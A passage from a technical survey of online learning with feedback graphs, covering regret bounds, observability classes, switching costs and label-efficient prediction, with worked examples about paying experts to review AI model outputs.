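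Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, proved an upper bound for undirected graphs that is correct at both ends:

expected regret ≤ 2√(eαT(2 + ln(K/α))),

or order √(αT(1 + ln(K/α))). The logarithm disappears when α = K and becomes ln K when α = 1.

Their algorithm replaces exponential weights with a more general rule. In each round, it selects the probabilities that minimise the total estimated loss plus a penalty on distributions that concentrate on a few actions. The penalty, called Tsallis entropy, has a parameter q, and the rule becomes exponential weights as q approaches 1. When q is one half, an action's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its estimated total loss, measured from a shifting baseline. Actions that look bad therefore keep more probability than under exponential weights, which adds exploration.

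The regret analysis resembles the one for exponential weights, but the sum of pₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) becomes a sum of pₜ(i)^(2−q)/Pₜ(i). Eldowa and colleagues show that this new sum is at most α^q, again by repeatedly removing an action together with its neighbours. With the best learning rate, the regret is at most

√(2αT × (K/α)^(1−q) / (q(1 − q))).

When α = K, the factor (K/α)^(1−q) is 1 for every q, and q = 1/2 minimizes the rest of the bound. When α is much smaller than K, a larger q reduces (K/α)^(1−q) but increases 1/(1 − q). The best compromise has 1 − q near 1/ln(K/α), which produces the logarithm in the bound. For 1,000 actions and α = 20, the paper's formula sets q to about 0.81.

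In this example, replacing ln K with 1 + ln(K/α) lowers the rate by about 16%, but the constants more than cancel the gain. The new bound is about 7,390, compared with 5,257 for Exp3-SET. The refinement is more useful when α is close to K.

Eldowa and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(αT ln K/ln α) for α of at least 2, so some logarithmic factor is generally necessary when α is below K. Their construction for eight actions and α = 2 labels each action with three binary digits. In every round, the adversary selects one of the three digits at random. Actions with the same value of that digit have the same loss, and playing one reveals the losses of the others. The learner is in effect playing three two-action bandit games, only one of which is active in each round.

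In general there are M = ln K/ln α such games with α choices each. Each game is active for about T/M rounds and adds regret of order √(αT/M), so the total is of order √(αTM). This construction needs a graph that changes from round to round. Eldowa and colleagues report that Chen, He and Zhang later proved a lower bound for fixed graphs made of separate cliques, which implies that the new upper bound is optimal up to constants for the worst graph with a given K and α. They describe the extension to directed graphs as considerably harder.

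### When the best action has a small loss

All of these rates grow with T, even if the best action almost never incurs a loss. Suppose the 1,000 actions are prompts for an AI model, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. If most outputs are good, the best prompt might give a wrong answer in only 1% of 100,000 rounds, for a total loss of 1,000. A regret of 1,414 would mean the learner gets more than twice as many wrong answers as the best prompt.

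First-order bounds, also called small-loss bounds, replace T with L*, the total loss of the best action. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* gives a bound of order √(αL*) + α for all strongly observable graphs, ignoring logarithms. In the example with α = 20, the bound is about 161. If the best prompt were always right, the bound would be of order 20 for any number of rounds.

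In the usual analysis of Exp3, the regret bound includes a term for the variance of the loss estimates. A first-order bound would follow if this term were always a small fraction of the learner's loss, because the learner's loss is L* plus the regret, and the inequality could be rearranged to bound the regret in terms of L*. But the fraction can be large when the learner seldom sees an action. For an action with weight p whose only incoming edge is a self-loop, the fraction is η/(p + η), where η is the learning rate. This approaches 1 as p becomes small.

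To prevent this, the algorithm chooses action j with a probability proportional to

pⱼ × Qⱼ/(Qⱼ + η),

where pⱼ is its Exp3 weight and Qⱼ is the probability of seeing its loss. The second factor is close to 1 for actions the learner often sees and much smaller for those it rarely sees. The rule is circular, because Qⱼ depends on the probabilities that the rule is supposed to determine. The algorithm therefore looks for a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged. It starts with equal probabilities and applies the rule repeatedly, with a small correction that ensures convergence.

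In an example with two actions that have only self-loops, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.05. Exp3 uses these weights unchanged, and the spread then adds regret equal to about 5% of the loss incurred on the first action and 33% of that incurred on the second. Without the small correction, the fixed point is 0.94 and 0.06. Choosing the second action less often saves some loss, which offsets most of the regret added on that action, and the net addition is about 9% of the learner's loss on either action. In a larger graph, the corresponding fraction is at most of order ηα, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is how the independence number α enters the bound.

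Lee, Luo and Zhang obtained a bound of order √((κ + 1)L*) in 2020, where κ is the clique-partition number of the actions with self-loops. Like ExpBan, their algorithm runs a separate learner inside each clique. All actions in a clique must reveal one another, so one-way edges don't help. In the chain of 100 routes, α is 1 but κ is 100, so the new bound is lower by a factor of about 10.

For the 1,000 prompts, the theorem's constants give a bound of about 5,800, slightly worse than the 5,257 for Exp3-SET, despite the theorem's better rate. Most of the 5,800 comes from the term of order α, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the better rate would improve on Exp3-SET's bound only in longer games.

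### Losses from fixed distributions

Guarantees against an adversary are looser than necessary in the stochastic version of the game, where each action's loss is drawn independently in every round from that action's fixed distribution. The gap Δᵢ is the difference between the average loss of action i and that of the best action. Because these gaps stay fixed as the number of rounds T grows, the regret can grow with the logarithm of T instead of its square root.

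Upper-confidence methods keep an average loss for each action and a margin of error that shrinks as observations accumulate. In each round, they choose the action with the lowest average loss minus its margin. (The name comes from the version with rewards, which adds the margin and chooses the highest total.) UCB-N adapts this to feedback graphs by including every observed loss in the averages, whichever action revealed it.

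Ruling out an action with gap Δ takes about ln T/Δ² observations. If Δ is 0.1 and T is 100,000, this is about 1,150. A bandit learner with 1,000 such actions would need over a million rounds. If the actions form 20 cliques of 50, the learner can share the observations within each clique and needs only about 23,000 rounds, at a cost of 0.1 each. According to Rouyer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Lykouris and others proved in 2020 that the regret of UCB-N on undirected graphs is of order

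ln(KT) × ln T × the largest sum of 1/Δᵢ over any independent set.

UCB-N never chooses an action just for its information, so it makes little use of a hub that looks bad. With a fixed gap, a hub can be useful even in a long game. Using it to rule out α other actions incurs regret of up to ln T/Δ², while trying them one by one incurs about α ln T/Δ, so using the hub leads to less regret when α is greater than 1/Δ. Rouyer and colleagues describe an algorithm by Buccapatnam and others that balances the regret from each action against the information it provides, and whose regret approaches the best possible rate as T grows.

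UCB-N also has no protection against an adversary, because it doesn't randomise. A learner rarely knows in advance whether the averages will stay fixed, so researchers have looked for "best-of-both-worlds" algorithms, which have a guarantee in either case without the learner needing to know which applies. Erez and Koren found the first for feedback graphs in 2021, but it was limited to undirected graphs and its bounds were based on cliques. Two papers in 2022 gave bounds based on independent sets instead.

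Rouyer and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3.G++, adds a small amount of exploration to Exp3.G. To choose which actions to explore, it selects the action with the smallest estimated gap, removes every action that this one reveals, and repeats with the rest. In the five-action graph, if the estimated order from best to worst is 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, the algorithm explores actions 2, 4 and 5. Actions 3 and 5 would also reveal everything, but the algorithm's selection lets it observe each action by playing one that appears at least as good.

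Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, instead adjust the learning rate as the game proceeds. Their method also covers strongly observable graphs with missing self-loops. The bounds below omit constants, and those in the last column also omit logarithms.

| Algorithm | Graphs | Regret with fixed distributions | Regret against an adversary |
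|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-N | undirected, with self-loops | ln(KT) ln T × largest sum of 1/Δᵢ over an independent set | no guarantee |
| Exp3.G++ | directed, with self-loops | (ln T)² × largest sum of 1/Δᵢ over a set with no two-way edges | √(αT) |
| Ito and colleagues | all strongly observable | (ln T)³ × α/(smallest gap) | √(αT) |

Dividing by the smallest gap can give a much larger value than summing 1/Δᵢ. If an independent set has 20 actions, one with a gap of 0.01 and 19 with a gap of 0.5, the sum of 1/Δᵢ is 138, but 20 divided by the smallest gap is 2,000. However, one-way edges don't reduce the stochastic bound for Exp3.G++, which can include all 100 routes in the chain, whereas the bound of Ito and colleagues uses α = 1.

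The logarithmic bounds also improve on √(αT) only in very long games. With α = 20 and every gap equal to 0.1, ignoring constants, the stochastic bound falls below √(αT) after about 300 million rounds for Exp3.G++ and about a trillion for the method of Ito and colleagues. Over 100,000 rounds, both algorithms have a stronger guarantee from the adversarial bound than from the stochastic one, even if the losses come from fixed distributions.

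Ito and colleagues also cover cases between the two extremes, where the losses come from fixed distributions but an adversary alters some of them. If the alterations total C and the regret bound without them is R, the new bound is of order R + √(CR), so a small amount of alteration raises the bound only slightly.

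## Choices that do not reveal their own loss

A charity that sends a tenant an AI model's answer may never find out whether the answer was right. In a feedback graph, such a choice has no self-loop, which means the learner doesn't see the loss it incurs. Some games with such choices are about as easy as full information. In others the minimax regret rises from order √T to order T^(2/3), and in some the learner cannot learn at all. Alon and colleagues determined in 2015 which graphs lead to which rate.

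### Three classes of graphs

An action is observable if at least one action, possibly itself, has an edge to it. An observable action is strongly observable if it has a self-loop or an edge from every other action, and weakly observable otherwise. The hardest action to observe determines the class of the whole graph, so one weakly observable action makes an otherwise strongly observable graph weakly observable.

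The five-action graph from the earlier sections is strongly observable. Removing the self-loop from action 4 makes the graph weakly observable, because only action 3 then reveals action 4's loss. Removing the self-loop from action 5 makes the graph unobservable, because no action then reveals action 5's loss.

In a weakly observable graph, the weak domination number δ takes over the role of α. It is the smallest number of actions whose edges reach every weakly observable action. When only action 4 has lost its self-loop, δ is 1, because action 3 alone is enough. The theorem of Alon and colleagues gives the minimax regret of every graph with at least two actions, up to logarithmic factors, if T is at least K³:

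| Graph | Minimax regret |
|---|---|
| strongly observable | √(αT) |
| weakly observable | δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| unobservable | T |

Ignoring constants, the rate for the five-action graph over a million rounds is about 1,732 with all the self-loops and 10,000 without the one on action 4.

Without the self-loop on action 5, the regret is at least T/4, or 250,000. The adversary forces this by tossing a coin before the game to decide whether action 5 has a loss of 0 in every round or a loss of 1 in every round. All other losses are one half. If action 5 has a loss of 1, each round spent on it adds a half to the regret, and if it has a loss of 0, each round spent on another action adds a half. Nothing the learner sees depends on the coin, so the regret grows by an average of a quarter per round whatever the learner does.

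### Apples, police officers and stars

In apple tasting, a problem that Helmbold and others introduced, the learner examines apples one at a time and either discards each one or ships it to market. Discarding a good apple or shipping a rotten one incurs a loss of 1. The learner tastes only the apples it discards, so discarding reveals the losses of both actions and shipping reveals neither. Shipping has no self-loop, but discarding, the only other action, reveals the loss of shipping. The graph is therefore strongly observable, and the regret is of order √T.

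This regret compares the learner with someone who always ships or always discards. A grower would rather compare it with a rule that uses each apple's appearance. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) extended Exp3.G to sets of such rules and proved that regret still grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, if the set isn't too complex. When one of the rules is always right, it matters more which action gives feedback. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties of apple. If exactly one variety is good, a learner can discard and taste every apple until it finds a good one, and it makes only one mistake. If exactly one variety is rotten, shipping is nearly always right but reveals nothing, and the expected number of mistakes is of order √T.

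The revealing-action problem extends the apple-tasting graph to more actions. One action always has a loss of 1 and reveals every loss, while the others reveal nothing. If there are at least two others, they are only weakly observable, because only the revealing action shows their losses. The weak domination number is then 1, and the regret is of order T^(2/3).

A missing self-loop does not worsen the regret rate if enough other actions reveal that action's loss. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who stands in one of K places each day. Criminals who see the officer run away unnoticed, and all other crimes appear in a daily report. The officer therefore learns what happened everywhere except where he stood. The feedback graph is the complete graph without its self-loops, and Exp3.G has regret of at most 5√(T ln K) on it, which is the full-information rate up to a constant.

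This is surprising, because a learner that has found a good action rarely sees its loss. If it chooses the action 99% of the time, it sees the loss in 1% of rounds, and its estimate of the loss can then be as large as 100. In the earlier analysis, the action would add 0.99/0.01 = 99 to the sum that measures the spread of the estimates. However, rescaling the weights cancels any change that affects all of them equally, and a large estimate for an action that holds 99% of the weight has nearly the same effect as such a change. Alon and colleagues use this to multiply the action's contribution by 1 minus its weight, which reduces it from 99 to 0.99. The argument requires enough exploration to keep every estimate from becoming too large for the learning rate.

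Small changes to a graph can move it into another class. In a complete graph with self-loops and at least three actions, removing one action's self-loop and one other edge into that action raises the rate from √(T ln K) to T^(2/3). In the star, where a hub reveals all the other actions, the regret is of order √(KT) if every action has a self-loop. Removing the self-loop of a single outer action leaves only the hub to reveal it, and the rate becomes T^(2/3). (Removing the hub's own self-loop would make the hub unobservable, because no other action has an edge to it.)

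Over a million rounds, losing a self-loop raises the star's rate from about 3,162 to 10,000 with 10 actions, but leaves it at 10,000 with 100 actions. In games shorter than about K³ rounds, the learner should already be using the hub to explore, as Kocák and Carpentier found, so it loses little when a self-loop disappears.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

The rate is higher because exploring can add more regret. In the bandit game, a learner compares two good actions by choosing them, and each observation adds at most the small difference between their losses to its regret. In a weakly observable graph, the learner may have to choose a bad action to get the same information.

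Every weakly observable graph contains three actions that show this. Action A has no self-loop, action B doesn't reveal A, and action C does. The adversary gives B an average loss of one half and C a loss of 1. It sets A's average loss to one half plus or minus a gap Δ, and the learner has to find out which. This takes about 1/Δ² observations of A, each of which requires a choice like C that costs about half a unit. If the learner never finds out, it may lose Δ in every round. Over a million rounds, the approximate costs are:

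| Gap Δ | Observations needed | Cost of detecting the gap | Cost of not detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

The learner can aim for the smaller of the two regrets, so the adversary chooses a gap that makes both large. Both are of order T^(2/3) when Δ is near T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for T = 1,000,000. If A had a self-loop, each observation would add only about Δ to the regret, and detecting the gap would add about 1/Δ in total. The worst gap would then be 0.001, where both regrets are √T, or 1,000.

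When there are more weakly observable actions, the adversary hides one that is better by a small gap Δ among about δ of them. If no choice reveals more than a few of these actions, the learner needs about δ/Δ² bad choices to find the better one. If it never finds it, its regret over T rounds is about ΔT. Setting δ/Δ² equal to ΔT gives Δ = (δ/T)^(1/3) and a regret of order δ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For the upper bound, Exp3.G needs only one change. Instead of exploring uniformly over all actions, it finds a set of δ actions that together reveal every weakly observable action, and it spends a share ξ of the rounds on that set. The learner then sees each weakly observable action with a probability of at least ξ/δ. This limits the spread of the estimates, because the sum of pₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) over those actions is at most δ/ξ. Each action with a self-loop adds at most 1 more. Any action without a self-loop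 that is still strongly observable has the same guarantee of being seen, apart from a minor exception when it belongs to the exploration set. The bound from the earlier analysis becomes

expected regret ≤ ξT + (ln K)/η + ηT(δ/ξ + K).

With η = ξ²/δ, the first term and the term containing δ/ξ are both ξT. The remaining logarithmic term is δ ln K/ξ², and it also equals ξT if

ξ = (δ ln K/T)^(1/3).

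The total is then about 3(δ ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus a term in K that is of at most the same order once T is at least K³ ln K/δ².

Suppose 80 actions reveal nothing and fall into eight groups of ten. Each group has one additional action that reveals itself and every action in its group, so K is 88 and δ is 8. Over a million rounds, the formula gives an exploration rate of about 3.3%, or roughly 4,100 rounds for each of the eight revealing actions. The regret bound is about 100,000, which is larger than the rate δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) of 20,000 because the bound also includes a constant and a logarithm.

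If the losses come from fixed distributions, the learner can instead explore only at the start and then commit to the action that looks best. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (2025) notes that this is nearly optimal when the learner chooses one action per round. It is still an open problem how well a learner can do on weakly observable graphs when it chooses several actions per round.

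### Why domination sets the price

In the example with 88 actions, α is 80 because no edge connects any two hidden actions. If each group had only five hidden actions, α would be 40, but δ would still be 8 and the rate would stay the same, apart from logarithmic factors.

The independence number matters when the learner can explore by choosing good actions. In the weakly observable game, choosing good actions may reveal nothing about them. The learner then has to explore by choosing bad actions. These all incur about the same loss, so it should choose the ones that reveal the most, and it needs δ of them.

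The exploration set doesn't have to reveal the losses of actions with self-loops, because the learner sees those losses when it chooses the actions. The ordinary domination number would count these actions too. Adding 100 actions that reveal only their own losses would raise it from 8 to 108, while δ would stay at 8. The regret from learning about those 100 actions grows only like √T, so in a long game it is smaller than the T^(2/3) term.

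Besides a large δ, the lower bound requires a set of hidden actions of which no single choice reveals many. To prove that such a set exists, Alon and colleagues start with all the weakly observable actions. Whenever some choice reveals more than a fraction 2 ln K/δ of those remaining, they remove everything it reveals. Removing every action this way would take fewer than δ steps, and the choices used would form a dominating set smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible. The process must therefore stop with some actions left, and no choice reveals more than that fraction of them.

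A random sample of the remaining actions then contains an independent set of at least δ/(50 ln K) actions, and no single choice reveals the losses of more than ln K of them. Both logarithms enter the lower bound on regret, which is of order (δ/ln² K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The upper bound is of order (δ ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is larger by a factor of about ln K.

### Sharing exploration more evenly

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Bandits with Graph Feedback*, narrowed this difference by allowing fractions in the exploration set. Suppose there are three hidden actions, X, Y and Z, and three revealing actions with self-loops. The first reveals X and Y, the second Y and Z, and the third X and Z. Any two of the revealing actions cover all three hidden ones, so δ is 2. If a learner explores using the first two equally often, it sees Y's loss every time it explores, but X's and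 Z's only half the time each. If it uses all three equally often, it sees each hidden action's loss two thirds of the time.

The fractional weak domination number δ* measures this improvement. Every action receives a number from 0 to 1, and for each action without a self-loop, the numbers of the actions that reveal it must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is δ*. In the example, each revealing action receives one half, so δ* is 1.5. Exploring in proportion to these numbers shows the learner each hidden action with a probability of at least 1/δ*. The regret bound becomes

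expected regret of order (δ* ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

δ* is never larger than δ, since whole numbers are still allowed. A linear program can also compute δ* efficiently, whereas finding the smallest dominating set is hard in a large graph. Chen and colleagues cover all actions without self-loops, while Alon and colleagues cover only the weakly observable ones. According to Ito and colleagues, this difference changes δ by at most 1.

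Chen and colleagues give a family of graphs in which δ is much larger than δ*. In one of them, the revealing actions are the 1,023 non-zero strings of ten binary digits, and the hidden actions are another copy of the same strings. A revealing string reveals a hidden one if they have an odd number of 1s in common positions. Each hidden string is revealed by 512 strings, so giving each revealing string a value of 1/512 covers every hidden string with a total just under 2. But any nine revealing strings miss at least one hidden string, because nine equations cannot determine ten binary digits, so δ is 10. Replacing δ with δ* lowers the regret bound for this graph by a factor of about 1.7. In general, the ratio of δ to δ* can grow like ln K.

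The lower bound is harder to improve. A difficult game needs a set of hidden actions of which any choice reveals at most one. In the example with X, Y and Z, such a set can contain only one action, since some choice reveals every two of them together. If fractions were allowed here too, each of the three could count as one half, for a total of 1.5. This fractional total equals δ* in every graph, by the duality theorem of linear programming, but an adversary cannot hide half an action. The ratio between the fractional and whole-number totals, called the integrality gap, therefore reduces the lower bound to

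(δ*/integrality gap)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The gap is 1 for trees and one-way rings, and it is bounded if the number of incoming edges per action is bounded. In these cases, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of order (ln K)^(1/3), which is about 1.9 for 1,000 actions. In arbitrary graphs, the gap can be of order K/δ*, and the true rate is still unknown.

The remaining logarithm is sometimes necessary. If the actions form two groups, and each action reveals the losses of all actions in the other group but none in its own, then δ is 2. Chen and colleagues prove that the regret is still of order (ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), because the learner has to distinguish the best action from the luckiest of many ordinary ones.

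### Easier losses

When losses come from fixed distributions, the regret can again grow with the logarithm of T, but exploring can still add more regret than it does when actions reveal their own losses. Ruling out an action with gap Δ takes ln T/Δ² observations. Each adds only Δ to the regret if the action has a self-loop, but may add close to 1 if a bad action has to reveal it. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the total is about 138 in the first case and 1,382 in the second. Ito and colleagues have an algorithm for weakly observable graphs whose regret in long games is of order δ(ln T)²/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap. Its regret against an adversary is also close to the minimax rate.

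*Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (Lee and Yoo, 2026) replaces δ with δ* in both guarantees, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm adds random noise to each action's estimated total loss and chooses the action with the lowest result. This is fast, but it doesn't provide the exact probabilities needed to weight observations. For actions without self-loops, the algorithm therefore uses only observations from exploration rounds, where δ* and the exploration rate determine the probabilities. The expected work per round is of order K ln K, regardless of the number of edges.

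Small losses help less on weakly observable graphs. Lee, Luo and Zhang prove in *A Closer Look at Small-loss Bounds for Bandits with Graph Feedback* (2020) that no typical first-order bound is possible on any such graph. If an algorithm's regret stays almost constant when the best action has no loss, some other sequence of losses makes its regret grow faster than T^(2/3). Exploring adds to the learner's loss even when one action is perfect, and an algorithm that avoids this added loss explores too little to do well on harder sequences.

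### The link to partial monitoring

Feedback graphs are a special case of partial monitoring, where the feedback can be any function of the learner's action and the adversary's outcome. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes. Apart from trivial games with no regret, the minimax regret is of order √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to logarithms. Roughly, the rate is √T if the learner can compare any two competing actions using feedback from those two alone, and T^(2/3) if it needs feedback from others. In a strongly observable graph, choosing each of two actions in turn always reveals both losses, but in a weakly observable graph the learner may need a third action. Alon and colleagues show that when losses are 0 or 1, translating a feedback graph into a partial monitoring game preserves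 the classes. Their theorem covers fewer games but also shows how regret depends on the graph.

The loss from asking for information can determine a problem's class. In a spam filter example by Lattimore and Szepesvári, the filter can label a message "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 for a mistake and no feedback. It can also answer "don't know", which adds a loss of c and reveals the truth. If c is above one half, guessing is always at least as good as asking, so the filter must accept extra loss to get information, and its regret is of order T^(2/3). If c is positive but at most one half, asking is a best choice when the two kinds of message are equally common, and regret falls to order √T. An expert review also reveals a loss, but it uses up part of a limited review budget, which leads to a different calculation.

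### When changing actions is expensive

Exploring can also increase the regret rate when every action has a self-loop. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2019) adds 1 to the loss whenever the learner changes its action. One of its examples is a bank that has to design a new marketing campaign each time it offers a different credit card. Under full information, the minimax rate is still √(T ln K), because the learner can observe every action's loss without switching. But for any undirected graph that isn't complete, regret is at least of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

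The domination number γ appears here for much the same reason as δ does in weakly observable graphs. Each switch adds a full unit to the learner's loss, even between two good actions, so the learner should switch to actions that reveal a lot. The algorithm by Arora and colleagues has regret of order γ^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while earlier work had α in place of γ. For a star with 1,000 outer actions, this lowers the bound by a factor of 10.

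On a star, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues learns only from the hub and never switches directly between two outer actions. It plays in blocks whose length is proportional to the current probability of choosing the hub. The learner can therefore stay at a good hub for a long time without losing much, and it visits a bad hub only rarely and briefly. For other graphs, the algorithm first divides the actions into stars around an approximately smallest dominating set. They prove a matching lower bound of γ^(1/3) T^(2/3) only for a certain class of graphs, so the best dependence on the graph remains open in general.

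## Expert review as a separate, paid action

A charity that wants to know whether an AI model's answer was right usually has to pay a solicitor to check it. In the revealing-action problem, the learner instead gets information by making a bad choice, which incurs a loss. With AI outputs, using an output and reviewing it are separate decisions, and experts' available hours often limit the number of reviews.

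### More output than people can review

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before merging.) By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

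The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Together with the growth in volume, this implies that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The remaining reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

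Developers did not revert a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that many defects don't lead to reverts, and that reverts are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also covers only one company, where developers chose when to start using AI.

Academic peer review may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a subcommittee can read in a review cycle, but the paper has no data on this.

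### What the vertices and edges stand for

The set-up closest to the earlier games is a system that repeatedly chooses among the same K kinds of response, such as 1,000 prompts or answer templates. In each round it uses one kind, and it can also pay for a review of any of the K kinds. Each kind i needs two vertices in the feedback graph, "use i" and "review i". Using i incurs its loss and reveals nothing. Reviewing i costs c and reveals the loss of i and of every kind similar to i, so edges run from "review i" to "use i" and to "use j" for each similar kind j. The system knows c in advance, so each review vertex also has a self-loop.

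If there are at least two kinds, this graph is weakly observable, because use vertices reveal nothing and so no use vertex has a self-loop or an edge from every other vertex. The weak domination number δ is therefore the smallest number of reviews that reach all K use vertices. It equals the domination number γ of the similarity graph, which has one vertex per kind. If the similarity graph is the five-action graph from the earlier sections, the full graph has ten vertices and δ is 2, because reviewing kinds 3 and 5 reveals every loss.

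In the game of Alon and colleagues, the learner chooses only one vertex per round, so it would have to review an output instead of using one. Here the learner can do both in the same round. The difference is small, since the learner loses at most 1 by giving up a round.

In another common set-up, the learner accepts or rejects each new output in a stream, as when a company decides whether to merge AI-written code. The graph has three vertices, with edges from "review" to "accept" and "reject". In apple tasting, rejecting an apple includes tasting it, but a company that rejects code doesn't find out whether it would have worked. Accepting and rejecting are therefore both weakly observable, and δ is 1.

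Always accepting and always rejecting are poor standards of comparison, so it makes more sense to compare the learner with a set of rules, such as 1,000 automated checkers. Each rule then replaces an action. One review scores all the rules at once, because the learner knows what each rule would have done with the output. The choice of rules can also account for similarity between outputs. For example, if the outputs fall into 20 groups and a rule makes one decision for each group, there are 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. The regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 14.

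Finally, someone may have a fixed batch of outputs and want a verdict on each. The vertices are the outputs, and an edge from one to another means that reviewing the first also settles the verdict on the second. Regret doesn't apply, because there are no repeated choices and no best action in hindsight. The task is a covering problem, and the minimum number of reviews needed to reach every output is the domination number γ. For example, a batch of 1,000 outputs with γ = 20 needs 20 reviews.

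If the outputs in the batch arrive one at a time, the reviewer can't plan ahead. A simple policy is to review an output only if it has no edge to one already reviewed. If edges run both ways, the reviewed outputs form an independent set, so the policy needs at most α reviews. But α can be much larger than γ. In the star with 99 outer vertices, the policy needs 99 reviews if the hub arrives last, although reviewing the hub alone would have been enough.

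### Label-efficient prediction

Label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997, is the natural starting point for both repeated games. The learner chooses an action in each of T rounds but sees the losses of all K actions only if it asks, which it may do at most m times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing Regret with Label-Efficient Prediction*, determined the best possible regret up to a constant factor.

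Their learner uses exponential weights and tosses a biased coin in each round to decide whether to ask. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that m is the average number of requests, so the coin comes up "ask" with probability m/T. When the learner sees a loss, it divides it by m/T. With 10,000 requests in 100,000 rounds, it asks about one round in ten and counts each loss ten times. The estimates are unbiased, and their second moment is at most T/m. The inequality for exponential weights from the earlier analysis then gives

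expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT²/(2m),

and the best learning rate η makes this T√(2 ln K/m). With 1,000 actions, the bound is about 3,717. It would be 1,175 if the learner asked in every round.

The coin matters because an adversary could exploit a fixed schedule. If the solicitor checked every tenth answer, the adversary could make the losses low in those rounds and high in the others.

Dividing the bound by T gives a regret per round of √(2 ln K/m), which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 1,000 actions, 5,526 requests keep the bound at 0.05 per round, whether there are ten thousand rounds or ten million. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) compares m to the sample size in statistics. The accuracy of an opinion poll similarly depends on the number of people interviewed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

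Their proof that no learner can do much better also resembles a polling problem. Suppose there are two actions, and the adversary secretly makes one right in a fraction 1/2 + Δ of rounds and the other right in the rest. If Δ is 1/(4√m), then m labels are too few to identify the better action reliably, and every learner chooses the wrong one at least 28% of the time on average. Each wrong choice adds 2Δ to the expected regret, so the total over T rounds is at least 0.28 × 2ΔT = 0.14T/√m. With 10,000 labels, the better action would be right 50.25% of the time. For larger K, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound with an additional factor of √(ln K).

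A "lazy" version of the learner keeps the same action until the next label arrives, and its expected regret has the same bound against an oblivious adversary. The charity could therefore use the same prompt until the solicitor's next verdict.

The guarantee is weaker for a single run than on average. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a single-run bound that holds with any chosen probability. In the example with 10,000 labels, that bound is about 25,400 at 95% probability, compared with 3,717 for the bound on the average.

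Small losses can help a great deal. If the best action has a total loss of L*, the bound improves to order

√(TL* ln(KT)/m) + T ln(KT)/m.

If one action is perfect, only the second term remains, which is about 184 in the example, ignoring constants. Lee, Luo and Zhang found that small losses help little on weakly observable graphs, but in their setting the loss from asking counts as regret, while here the requests have a separate budget.

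A learner can also save labels by choosing when to ask for them. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations of 50,000 rounds in which a learner adjusted its probability of asking as it went. It asked for far fewer labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than with every label. The lower bound rules out such savings in the worst case, so they depend on favourable data.

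### Reviewing before use

Label-efficient prediction assumes the verdict comes after the learner has acted, but an earlier review can also prevent a mistake. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), an expert names the best action before the learner chooses, but only in m of the T rounds. If the learner sees losses only in those rounds, its regret is of order T²/m² instead of T/√m once m exceeds about T^(2/3). With 10,000 queries in 100,000 rounds, the regret is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

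The improvement is large because regret compares the learner with a single action used in every round. In a round with a query, the learner gets the best action of that round, which is often better than the best single action. If two actions are almost equally good overall, these gains outweigh what the learner loses by choosing the wrong one in other rounds. To cause regret, the adversary must make the actions differ more, which helps the learner find the better one sooner.

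However, picking the best of 1,000 responses to a question takes much more work than checking one. A solicitor who corrects an answer before it goes out comes closer to this model than one who only marks it as wrong.

### Paying for each observation

A request in label-efficient prediction reveals all K losses, but a solicitor who reads one answer may learn nothing about the others. Seldin and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, charge for each observation separately. The learner can observe as many actions as it likes in each round at a cost of c each, and it tries to minimise its regret plus its payments. Their algorithm achieves a total of order

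(cK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

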